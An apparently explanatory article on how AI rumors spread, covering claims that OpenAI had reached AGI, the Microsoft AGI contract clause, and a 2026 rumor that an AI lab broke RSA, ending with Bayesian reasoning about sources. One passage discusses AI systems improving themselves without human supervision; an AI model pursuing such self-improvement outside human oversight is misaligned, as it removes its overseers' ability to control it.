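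In August 2025, traders on a play-money prediction market, *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025 that a major AI …*, put the chance at 10% that evidence would emerge that some lab had believed it had AGI before October 2023. Some of that 10% may have reflected the vagueness of the term "AGI" rather than faith in Apples. One trader who bet "yes" explained that some people already considered GPT to be AGI.

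### Old rumors attach to Q*

When the Q* story broke in November 2023, people quickly connected it to Apples. The Decoder suggested that the discovery Altman had mentioned at the Asia-Pacific summit might be the one behind the September post. The dates don't fit well, because Altman had described the discovery as a couple of weeks old, and Apples had posted almost two months before he spoke. Apples also brought up the code name "Zero". The Information had reported that Ilya Sutskever started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021, so it is hard to tell whether Apples was leaking inside information or repeating published news.

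An anonymous letter also appeared on the message board 4chan. Its author, supposedly an insider, claimed that Q* had broken AES-192, the AES cipher with a 192-bit key. Nobody has authenticated the letter.

WinBuzzer's *Is OpenAI’s Q* AI Model a Threat to Humanity?* (2023) warned that the letter was unverified, but it listed code-breaking among Q*'s rumored abilities, beside the school-level mathematics that Reuters' source had described. Readers who skimmed the list could easily miss that the code-breaking claim came from an anonymous 4chan post.

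### Hints from named employees

Some later claims came from OpenAI staff who used their own names. On December 6, 2024, just after the full version of o1 came out, the engineer Vahid Kazemi wrote on X, "In my opinion we have already achieved AGI". Windows Central's *We have already achieved AGI. It’s even more clear with O1* quotes his argument that OpenAI's models, though not better than every human at every task, were "better than most humans at most tasks".

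Kazemi's wording was similar to that of Apples' post, but Kazemi was openly giving an opinion about o1, a model anyone could try for the price of a subscription, rather than leaking a secret. Anyone who disagreed could test the model and argue about the definition of AGI.

The origin of the January 2025 rumors is less clear. OpenAI had just announced o3, and its staff were posting excited teasers about the new reasoning models. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reports that fans took these as signs that the company had AGI. The writer Gwern Branwen then offered a theory of why the staff seemed so happy. Reasoning models could produce data for training better models, so OpenAI might have passed a point after which "o4 or o5" would automate the rest of AI research.

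Branwen's theory was a reasonable guess about the technology, but the evidence for a secret threshold was mainly the mood of some posts. Employees might have sounded euphoric because they had seen AGI, because o3 was good, or because they were promoting a product, and the teasers fit all three explanations. Once Branwen's post had circulated, fans could cite it as support for the rumor, even though it was partly based on the same teasers.

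On January 20, Altman complained that "twitter hype is out of control again". He told fans to cut their expectations "100x" and wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He had helped raise those expectations earlier that month by blogging that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, also objected to "vague AI hype" and said plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

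After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April, people could see that it reasoned better than o1, but that did little to settle whether the company had come close to AGI.

### How a claim of AGI can be both true and false

Kazemi's claim shows how much depends on the definition. Here is how o1 would have fared in December 2024 under four of them:

| Definition of AGI | Did o1 meet it? |
|---|---|
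| Kazemi's: better than most humans at most tasks | Arguably, if "tasks" means questions that a model can answer in text |
| Google DeepMind's "competent" level: better than half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Doubtful, since the comparison is with people who have the relevant skill |
| OpenAI's Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No, because a person had to direct it and it could not do most jobs |
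| The 2023 Microsoft–OpenAI agreement: able to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI had not shown this, and was losing money |

The comparison group alone can change whether a model counts as AGI. Most people can't draft a contract, so a model may beat most humans at it and still be worse than nearly every lawyer. Autonomy also matters, because a model that answers each legal question well may still be unable to run a case for six months.

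The Algorithmic Bridge predicted in 2023 that an influential person, probably Altman, would sooner or later declare in earnest that AGI had been achieved, and that outside researchers without access to the system could not refute it. This is a serious problem when the model is secret, but outsiders can at least agree on what a public model does, even if they disagree about whether to call it AGI.

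### When AGI was a contract term

For several years, a great deal of money also depended on the definition of AGI. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and gained the right to sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, those rights would not cover the new technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through press reports and the companies' public statements.

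The Charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute between companies. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement replaced it with a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems were *able* to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is easier to measure but has little to do with intelligence, since a narrow but very profitable system might pass while one that did brilliant science might fail if the results were given away.

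The companies revised the terms on October 28, 2025. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify it, Microsoft (2025) announced. Quite a lot depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service in selling access to OpenAI's models through an API (an interface for other companies' software), would last until AGI.
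- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Even so, OpenAI stood to gain and Microsoft to lose from a declaration of AGI, which explains why the companies wanted a panel. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or which definition of AGI they would use. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

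Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the arrangement. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* gives the same terms. Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The full contract is not public, but neither company has since described any payment or right that depends on AGI.

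### What Altman and Brockman said in 2026

In December 2025, Altman said on the Big Technology Podcast that nobody had ever defined AGI properly, Windows Central reported. He proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by" and moving on to defining superintelligence.

In early 2026, Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi* quotes both remarks.

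In July Altman went further, saying on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Fortune (2026) reported this as a claim that the moment when AI surpasses humans had arrived. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) disputes the claim, using the 1993 definition by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, under which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control. It argues that a finished language model cannot change its own weights, and that people still start every training run.

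That is a good objection to the literal claim, but frozen weights don't rule out the process Vinge described. A lab could use each model to help build the next one, and the cycle could speed up even though no model changes itself. It's harder to say how much of that work people still do.

In August, Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. Unlike most such claims, this forecast has a deadline, but OpenAI could meet it just by calling one of its own systems AGI.

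OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to declaring AGI on September 3, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. "Welcome to the AGI era," he told reporters. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which seems fair, at least for Brockman's use of it. With the clause gone, OpenAI could make such statements without starting a dispute over Microsoft's rights, so listeners learn less from them.

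In November an interviewer at a Semafor conference asked Altman whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. He answered that it was hard to draw a clear line, just as one couldn't say that AGI had been absent and then suddenly appeared. A clip of the answer went viral as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI. *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) ("Altman announces that AGI has been achieved?"), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that the clip left out what Altman said next, which was that OpenAI used its AI to speed up work on new models but was "absolutely not" letting AI design them and keep improving itself without human supervision. He said OpenAI could have gone further but had slowed down because it couldn't guarantee that this would be safe.

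By December 6 Altman was saying humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. In July he had said we were already in it. Better models can't explain that reversal, so his wording is evidently too loose to track progress inside OpenAI. His remark about unsupervised self-improvement is more useful, because it describes a practice that a leaked document or a witness could contradict.

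### Why hints become rumors

The best-known account of how rumors spread comes from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, American psychologists who studied rumors during the Second World War. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947) they proposed a rule:

R ~ i × a

Here *R* is the amount of rumor in circulation, *i* is how important the subject is to the people who might pass the rumor on, and *a* is how ambiguous the evidence is. They multiplied the two because they thought a rumor needs both. Few Americans know the price of camels in Afghanistan, but they don't spread rumors about it because few of them care. They don't spread rumors about their own address either, because they already know it, even though it matters to them.

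Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick tested the idea at a girls' school in 1955. The principal walked into certain classes and took a pupil away for the day without explaining why. The girls in those classes talked and speculated about it much more than girls in uninterrupted classes. This fits the rule, though the event may also have made them anxious.

Later work suggests that anxiety matters in its own right. In a 1973 experiment, Susan Anthony planted a rumor that a high school might cut its clubs, and the rumor spread more among anxious students than among calm ones. Ralph Rosnow, who reviewed the research in 1980 and 1991, found that anxiety predicted the spread of rumors better than uncertainty did. He also found that people are more likely to pass on rumors they believe. The Dutch psychologist A. Chorus had suggested in 1953 that the product should be divided by the listeners' critical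 sense.

Apples' post of September 18, 2023 shows both the appeal of the rule and its limits. The subject was extremely important to readers of r/singularity, who had joined a forum about it. The post was also very ambiguous. Apples didn't name a lab or model or define AGI, and readers couldn't tell who Apples was or whether the post was serious. They could fill each gap with whatever they found most plausible or exciting. Two months later, for example, WinBuzzer reported that Apples had meant AGI "within OpenAI".

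Apples' GPT-4 post in March also mattered to AI enthusiasts, but it included a date, so the uncertainty could last only ten days. OpenAI released the model on March 14, which ended the speculation. The AGI post had no date, and people were still betting on it two years later.

The rule is less useful for explaining *when* the post took off. Apples' words were as important and as ambiguous on September 18 as on September 26, but they reached a wide audience only after Altman repeated them. He brought far more listeners and a reason to take the words seriously, and the formula includes neither. The rule could still explain the timing if his joke made the situation more ambiguous, because people now had to decide whether it was an admission. But nobody has measured *i* or *a* for the post, so the rule could be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards.

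The rule also doesn't distinguish true rumors from false ones. An accurate leak about an important project can be as ambiguous as an invented one, and a false claim can spread even when it is unambiguous. For example, people who shared the Semafor clip as Altman's announcement of AGI were passing on a clear statement that he had not made.

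## The encryption rumor of November 2026

In the last week of November 2026, a rumor spread that an AI lab had broken the encryption that protects banks, governments and private messages. It grew out of an accurate report that Anthropic had an important unpublished result about encryption. Within a couple of days, people were repeating that a lab had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used kind of encryption that the result did not affect. Anthropic published the work on November 30, so outsiders can compare what insiders knew with what the rumor claimed.

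### Why people were ready to believe it

Similar rumors had been coming true for weeks. On November 24, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who once worked at OpenAI, summarized the latest news on his widely read blog, in the post *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). Anthropic had just proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. On November 23, first Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved a conjecture from the 1970s about which calculations are inherently slow. The two labs had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve.

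The refutation matters for encryption because nobody has proved that RSA or any other public-key method (one that lets strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key) is secure. Cryptographers trust these methods because skilled people have tried and failed for decades to solve the underlying mathematical problems quickly. AI had now overturned one old assumption about what is hard to compute, and it was reasonable to wonder which would be overturned next. Anthropic's attack on HAWK that summer had already shown that its models could find weaknesses that specialists had missed.

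### November 16 to 26: a briefing and a blog post

Anthropic shared drafts of its papers with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026), a hostile account by a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, adds that Anthropic employees presented the result that day at a conference at MIT. The audience included people from the cryptocurrency business. Owners of digital coins prove their ownership with digital signatures, so a thief who could forge the signatures could spend the coins.

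The news then traveled among cryptographers for more than a week before it reached the public. The first prominent hint came from Aaronson, in a post whose title was an expletive repeated four times. *AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns* (Faisal, 2026) dates the post to November 25, while Recht dates it to Thanksgiving, November 26. Most of the post was about a dinner at which Aaronson and some friends had read the abstracts of new OpenAI papers. He also wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the labs were sitting on "one or more bombshells" in cryptography.

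The sentence was true, as far as anyone can now tell. It did not name a lab or an encryption method, or specify whether the bombshell was a working attack or a theorem. Theorists use the word "bombshell" loosely. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson had earlier applied it to two papers that made future quantum computers look somewhat easier to build or use. Neither paper let anyone break a code at the time. Readers who didn't know how theorists use the word could easily assume that a bombshell in cryptography meant something was no longer secure.

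### November 27: two claims in one post

Recht reports that on Friday, November 27, someone posted on X about rumors that an AI company had cracked 2048-bit RSA. An RSA public key contains a very large number that its owner made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who could find the two primes could read the owner's messages. In 2048-bit RSA, the number is 2,048 binary digits long, or about 617 decimal digits, and no known method can factor a well-chosen number of that size on an ordinary computer in a useful time.

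That claim would have been unusually easy to prove without revealing the lab's method. A skeptic could multiply two large primes, send the lab the product and ask it to find the primes. Nobody reported such a test, but this is weak evidence against the claim, because a lab that wanted to hide the ability would refuse to take part.

Journalists and investors were by then asking Aaronson about RSA, and he answered that afternoon with a comic sketch. In Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, a writer for an invented financial newsletter interrupts his Thanksgiving dinner to ask whether the labs have broken RSA, and which cryptocurrencies to sell. The reply that Aaronson gives in the sketch keeps two claims apart:

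- He had "specific information" that the labs would soon release a major theoretical advance in codebreaking. It would put no system in use in imminent danger.
- He had separately heard "endless rumors and speculations" about other discoveries, including some that would be dangerous at once if they were real. He had nothing specific on those.

Everything he said about the coming release proved right within three days, though he may have been wrong to expect more than one lab to publish, since only Anthropic did. He said the other rumors were worth taking seriously anyway because earlier rumors about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had turned out to be correct, and because it would be "astonishing" luck if every current encryption method survived AI mathematicians. Both are reasons to expect that some method will be broken eventually. They are much weaker reasons to think that a lab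 had already broken one that week, and they give no reason to think it was RSA rather than another method.

He later wrote that he could not trace the "chain of custody" of the more alarming rumors. He didn't know who had started them, or whether the people who repeated them to him had all heard them from the same person.

Some people combined a well-sourced claim that involved no immediate danger with a frightening claim that nobody could source, which made the frightening claim seem well sourced too.

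### November 28 and 29: the story grows

The Guardian reported the story on Saturday. It noted that no company had announced such a discovery, but its headline, as Recht quotes it, referred to revelations that "could cause global chaos". Other outlets left out more of the context. The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) attributed the belief in bombshells to "the leading experts" in general and began by saying that AI was no longer a force for good.

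The same day, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published a more careful assessment. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat. Coinbase also said that no public information confirmed the RSA rumor, which claimed that someone had found a "polynomial-time" method for factoring, meaning one whose running time grows only moderately as the numbers get longer. The company could not know whether the labs had unpublished results.

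On Sunday Elon Musk endorsed the RSA rumor, according to Recht. His support brought the claim a huge audience but added no evidence, since nothing suggests that Anthropic had briefed him.

Also on Sunday, a post on X appeared to confirm the rumor. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced that cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on how to disclose a break in an encryption method and notify the people affected. Its website listed 21 members and a "Forthcoming statement". Weis soon added that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not meant as a veiled announcement, but people had already read it as one. Reuters later reported that the group's appearance had helped fuel the speculation.

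The group was decent evidence that some result was coming, since 21 academics rarely organize for no reason. About a third of the members are known mainly for work on lattices, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, and one of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, had helped design two of those standards. A reader who knew the field might have guessed from the membership that the problem involved lattices and not RSA. Matthew Green, who had written about the limits of the HAWK attack in the summer, was also a member.

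### The hash

Anthropic had also briefed Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano. He wanted to show that he knew what was coming without giving it away, so he posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its string. Hoskinson could reveal the title after publication, and anyone could check that it matched the hash.

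Publishing a hash of a title keeps the title secret only if outsiders can't guess it. Michael DeBono used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable to generate plausible titles, hashed them and found one whose hash matched Hoskinson's. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, found the episode extremely funny. Hoskinson could have prevented it by adding a few dozen random characters to the title before hashing it, a standard precaution that makes guessing impractical.

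The paper's title began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank", which was enough for a cryptographer to rule out most of the weekend's speculation. The algorithm needed a quantum computer, attacked lattices, and had nothing to do with factoring.

Most people could not read the title that way, and the press was still relying on anonymous sources. On Monday, November 30, Reuters' *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026) cited three people who were not authorized to speak. Reuters had the subject right but could not determine what the problem was. Its sources said much would depend on whether the flaw was theoretical or easy to exploit, a question Aaronson had answered publicly on Friday. Anthropic had not answered Otto's questions on Sunday and did not immediately reply to Reuters.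 It published four papers on Monday evening.

### What Anthropic had found

Quantum computers use the behavior of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large one could factor numbers efficiently and so break RSA. No existing quantum computer is close to doing this, but governments and companies have begun replacing RSA in case one is built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose two main replacements that rely on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

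A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Much of lattice cryptography rests on a problem called learning with errors, which can be written as

b = A·s + e (mod q)

Here *A* is a public table of numbers, *s* is a list of secret numbers, *e* is a list of small random errors, and "mod q" means that the arithmetic wraps around at *q*, as hours do at 12. An attacker sees *A* and *b* and wants to find *s*. Without the errors, a computer could find *s* almost instantly using the textbook method for simultaneous equations. But that method repeatedly combines equations, and each combination makes the errors larger, until they hide the answer. Recovering *s* amounts to finding the grid point closest to a given location, which gets extremely hard as the number of dimensions grows.

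A completely random *A* takes up a lot of space, so the designers of ML-KEM build it from a few repeating blocks. In the middle of the standard's three security settings, *A* has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries, all generated from 2,304 numbers. This makes the system faster and its keys smaller, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Aaronson writes that he had asked people since 2022 why they would "dance on the ledge" like this when they could simply accept larger keys, and he never got an answer that fully satisfied him.

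Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as n<sup>3</sup>, but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2<sup>n</sup>. A typical quasi-polynomial is n<sup>log n</sup>. Cryptographers had believed that every attack on these structured lattices would take exponential time, even on a quantum computer. A modest increase in key size would then always be enough to make an attack infeasible, but the same increase adds much less security against a quasi-polynomial attack.

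An algorithm can have this advantage at very large sizes and still be useless at the sizes people use. The table below compares an exponential method with a quasi-polynomial one that has a large constant in its exponent. The formulas are invented for illustration and do not come from Anthropic's paper.

| Problem size *n* | Exponential method, 2<sup>n</sup> steps | Quasi-polynomial method, n<sup>16·log₂ n</sup> steps |
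|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>1,024</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>1,024</sup> | 2<sup>1,600</sup> |
| 65,536 | 2<sup>65,536</sup> | 2<sup>4,096</sup> |

The quasi-polynomial method performs far better than the alternative in the last row and far worse in the first. The real algorithm behaves similarly. Otto reports that at the sizes in actual use, it is far slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves much too slow to be a practical threat.

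The review group estimated that breaking today's systems this way would take at least about 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a 302-digit number. A machine that had performed a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and member of the group, told NPR that the attack mattered only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of reports by NPR, CBS News and others, quotes him and adds that the machine would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

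Even if somebody made the algorithm vastly more efficient, an attacker would need a large working quantum computer to run it. Aaronson also points out that systems already using these lattice methods apparently don't rely on them alone. They typically combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both.

| Method | Underlying problem | Best-known quantum threat | Effect of Anthropic's papers |
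|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Factoring large numbers | Shor's algorithm, efficient on a large enough machine | None |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Structured lattices | Anthropic's algorithm in theory; older attacks are faster at real sizes | Less confidence over the long run |
| Slower lattice methods without the repeating pattern | General lattices | No efficient attack known | More confidence, from the other three papers |
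| HQC, NIST's backup for ML-KEM | Error-correcting codes | No efficient attack known | None |

Experts still disagree about how much the result matters. Recht called it "a total nothing result" that should not impress even theorists. A researcher who reviewed it before publication told NPR that it was a surprise "as a theoretical matter", and Aaronson considered it a huge development. Recht believes that nobody will ever build a useful quantum computer. On that view, any quantum attack is pointless, including Shor's, but so are the standards that Anthropic studied, because NIST adopted them to protect against such computers. Recht also described the target as one particular proposed scheme, but the algorithm is aimed at the mathematics of two finished US standards.

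Aaronson overstated the threat when he wrote, before reading the paper, that some of the main forms of post-quantum encryption were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He had a point in the theorists' sense of "secure", which means that no attack's running time grows slowly enough to count as efficient as keys get longer. But a bank that wants to know whether a quantum computer could read its traffic needs the number of operations an attack would take, which is still astronomical. Anthropic took a middle position, saying it was somewhat less sure of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in the long run but still counted them among the strongest public-key methods available.

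### Who behaved badly?

Recht blamed Anthropic for embargoing a harmless result, its cryptographer friends for letting the rumors spread, and Aaronson for starting a whisper campaign. He argued that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had put the paper online and boasted about it. The Financial Times called Aaronson's post "very annoying", and one person on X demanded that Aaronson's university fire him.

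Aaronson replied that his only offense was having "refused to lie" when commenters on his blog asked him directly. He compared the affair to a closed bag that he was almost sure held a cat, because he had heard meowing. Others had told him that the bag also held venomous snakes and live Ebola, which he could neither confirm nor dismiss.

That is a fair description of what Aaronson wrote on November 27, and his critics gave him too little credit for it. It is a weaker defense of the earlier post. He could have declined to comment without lying to anyone, as people who know about embargoed work usually do. Recht also places the remark about bombshells in the body of the post, which suggests Aaronson brought up the subject himself. Most of the harm probably came from what the remark left out. If he had written that the result was theoretical and endangered no system in use, as he did a day or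 two later, the RSA story would have had much less basis. Perhaps he felt he could not say that much at first. In the later post, he told his imaginary caller there was more he could not discuss on the record.

There is a good case for the embargo itself. In 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen publicly posted a paper claiming an efficient quantum attack on a lattice problem close to the ones behind NIST's new standards. AQtive Guard's *a close call lattice cryptography safe for now* reports that leading experts examined it for more than a week, partly in a shared Discord chat, before they found a mistake that invalidated the claim. Until then, nobody could tell companies whether to stop adopting the standards. If Anthropic's proof had contained a similar mistake, private reviewers could have caught it without alarming anyone.

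Reviewers also needed time to work out how dangerous the result was. A quick improvement may make an algorithm practical even if its first version is not, and the specialists Anthropic briefed were the people most likely to find one. If they had, the companies running the affected systems would have wanted to hear about it before attackers did. The two-week embargo was short by the standards of computer security, and shorter than the one Anthropic had kept for HAWK.

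But the Chen episode also supports open publication. A crowd of volunteers found the mistake within days, and the paper was still useful. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier welcomed it as work that would draw researchers into a neglected area. Anthropic could also have taken a middle course, as Google did when it found a way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of digital signature with fewer resources. Google released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result exists without revealing how it works. Aaronson described that case in his earlier post on quantum bombshells.

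The strongest criticism of Anthropic concerns the last few days. By November 27 people already knew the result existed, so the embargo kept only its limits secret, and those were reassuring. Aaronson could not understand why the company didn't release the paper once the rumors had started. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that according to Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, Anthropic postponed publication twice while speculation grew. If the reviewers had asked for more time to check the proof, a delay was defensible. But Anthropic could still have told the public, without helping an attacker, that the result required a quantum computer and did not affect RSA.

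### What publication did not settle

The papers ended the argument about what Anthropic had been holding back in this case, but they could not rule out that the labs had other undisclosed results. The claim that a lab had broken RSA-2048 was false as a description of Anthropic's result. The papers neither supported nor disproved the broader claim that some lab might be able to do it, which remained unsupported.

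The vaguer rumors soon looked more plausible. On December 3, Simons (2026) reported in *US govt and AI companies just sounded the alarm on security systems* that, according to the US government, AI companies had disclosed further discoveries that posed a "significant" threat to widely used security systems. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, in *AI #197* as writing that there were worse things than cracking RSA-2048. Neither statement identifies a broken system, so they don't show that the people who had named RSA the week before were right. But they suggest that Aaronson was right not to dismiss rumors he could not trace.

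It is also unclear how long the lattice attack will stay impractical. The review group considered improvements likely but would not predict whether they would ever threaten real systems. Aaronson noted that researchers very often shrink the large constants in a new algorithm. According to Inquisitr, a relatively simple switch to closely related lattice methods could block the attack, though organizations that have just moved to the new standards would have to pay for another change.

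Outsiders also had no way to measure how much of the work the AI had done. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who read the findings before publication, wrote that the result "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude". Anthropic had used unreleased models, so nobody else could repeat the attempt.

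## How far a rumor should change what one believes

Someone who read on November 27, 2026 that an AI lab had cracked RSA-2048 could not check the claim, but still had to decide how seriously to take it. Readers can use probability theory to work out how much a piece of evidence should change their belief in a rumor, though not whether the rumor is true, and to catch common mistakes such as counting one source twice.

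### From a starting guess to a new probability

A listener should first state the claim narrowly enough that it could turn out to be false. "AI has broken encryption" is too vague, whereas "On November 27, 2026, a frontier lab could factor any 2048-bit RSA number within a month on existing computers" specifies an ability, a date and the equipment.

The next step is to choose a starting probability, which statisticians call the prior. It should leave the rumor out and is usually best based on past frequency. RSA dates from 1977 and, as Recht points out, is still in use. If something has not happened in *n* tries, a rule of thumb called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens on the next try at 1/(n + 2). After 49 years without a public break of large RSA keys, that gives 1/51, or about 2%, for the coming year. But that record comes from human codebreakers, and the AI models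 of 2026 have found weaknesses that humans missed, so a higher number is reasonable, though no formula gives the right one.

The listener then estimates a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, or how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a certain kind of source would come forward 40% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4. People tend to think about the first percentage and forget the second. Employees' posts would probably sound awed if their lab had built AGI, but if they sound awed about every new model, the ratio is close to 1 and the posts are almost no evidence of AGI.

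Bayes' rule combines the prior with the ratio:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Here *H* is the claim and *E* is the evidence. The left side is the new odds, the first bracket is the old odds, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of a/(a + b).

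The numbers in the following example are invented.

| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One source | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Then a second, independent source | 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Or a second source who only repeats the first | 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Or a second source who is partly independent | 1.5 | 6 to 19 | 24% |

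Even after two independent sources, the claim is still slightly less likely than not, because it was so unlikely to begin with. Evidence against the claim has a likelihood ratio below 1. If a well-placed expert denied the story after the first source had spoken, and the denial had a ratio of 1/4, the probability would drop from 17% back to 5%.

The result depends heavily on the likelihood ratios, which are guesses. Two independent sources raise a 5% probability to 17% if each has a ratio of 2, and to 84% if each has a ratio of 10. A listener who can't choose between these ratios should give a wide range of probabilities.

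### When several sources are really one

The likelihood ratio for a second source has to account for what the first source already said. Someone who merely repeats the first source's story would do so whether or not it was true, so the ratio is 1 and the repetition adds no evidence.

The belief that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters shows how one remark can look like wide agreement. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that, from talking to OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have "about 100 trillion parameters" and to be several years away. GPT-3 had 175 billion. A month later, a writer repeated the number in an article that got 100,000 views, and has since apologized in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*. The article's headline dropped "about", and its text changed "several years" to "a few years". Other people then put the number in charts,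 two of which drew five million views on Twitter.

Altman had denied the number at an online meetup soon after the article appeared, but the charts spread fastest more than a year later, when ChatGPT had made people curious about what came next. Someone who saw the claim on Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit might have thought three sources agreed, though all three probably went back to Feldman, who was describing another company's product.

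A similar chain formed on March 27, 2023, when Chen (2023), a developer, wrote on Twitter of having "been told" that GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. The site BGR reported the tweets, and Windows Central's *Get ready for the next big thing in chatting* cited BGR. Windows Central's headline described the model as "coming at the end of 2023", though Chen had given a date only for the end of training. Chen also wrote that this was not a consensus at OpenAI, only that "non zero people there" believed it, a much weaker claim that would be true if a single employee did.

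People can hear their own news back as a rumor. In early September 2026, a colleague told Tristan Buckmaster of a rumor that Anthropic had resolved a major open problem. The colleague had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from somebody else. Buckmaster realized that the rumor was probably about his own work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic.

*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that during the encryption scare, Elon Musk said he had heard the RSA claim "from a few people". Outsiders can't tell whether those people had heard it from one another. The article's headline described Germany's cybersecurity agency as warning that someone might have cracked RSA, but the agency had said only that its experts were reviewing such claims, which a careful agency would do whether or not they were true.

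Most pairs of sources are only partly independent. For example, two researchers may have watched the same demonstration and formed separate opinions of it. The second opinion adds some evidence, but both will be wrong if the demonstration was misleading.

### One alarm among hundreds of employees

Outsiders mostly hear from employees who have something alarming to report. Hardly anyone forwards a post saying that nothing much happened at work.

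Suppose that a lab has 500 employees and that each has a 0.5% chance of passing on a mistaken alarm in a given year. These numbers are also invented. If the employees make their mistakes independently, the chance of at least one alarm in a year when nothing has happened is

1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup> ≈ 92%

News that "somebody inside the lab is frightened" can't be strong evidence of a breakthrough if there is a 92% chance of such an alarm without one. Even if a real breakthrough made an alarm certain, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.92, or about 1.09, which would raise a prior of 5% to 5.4%.

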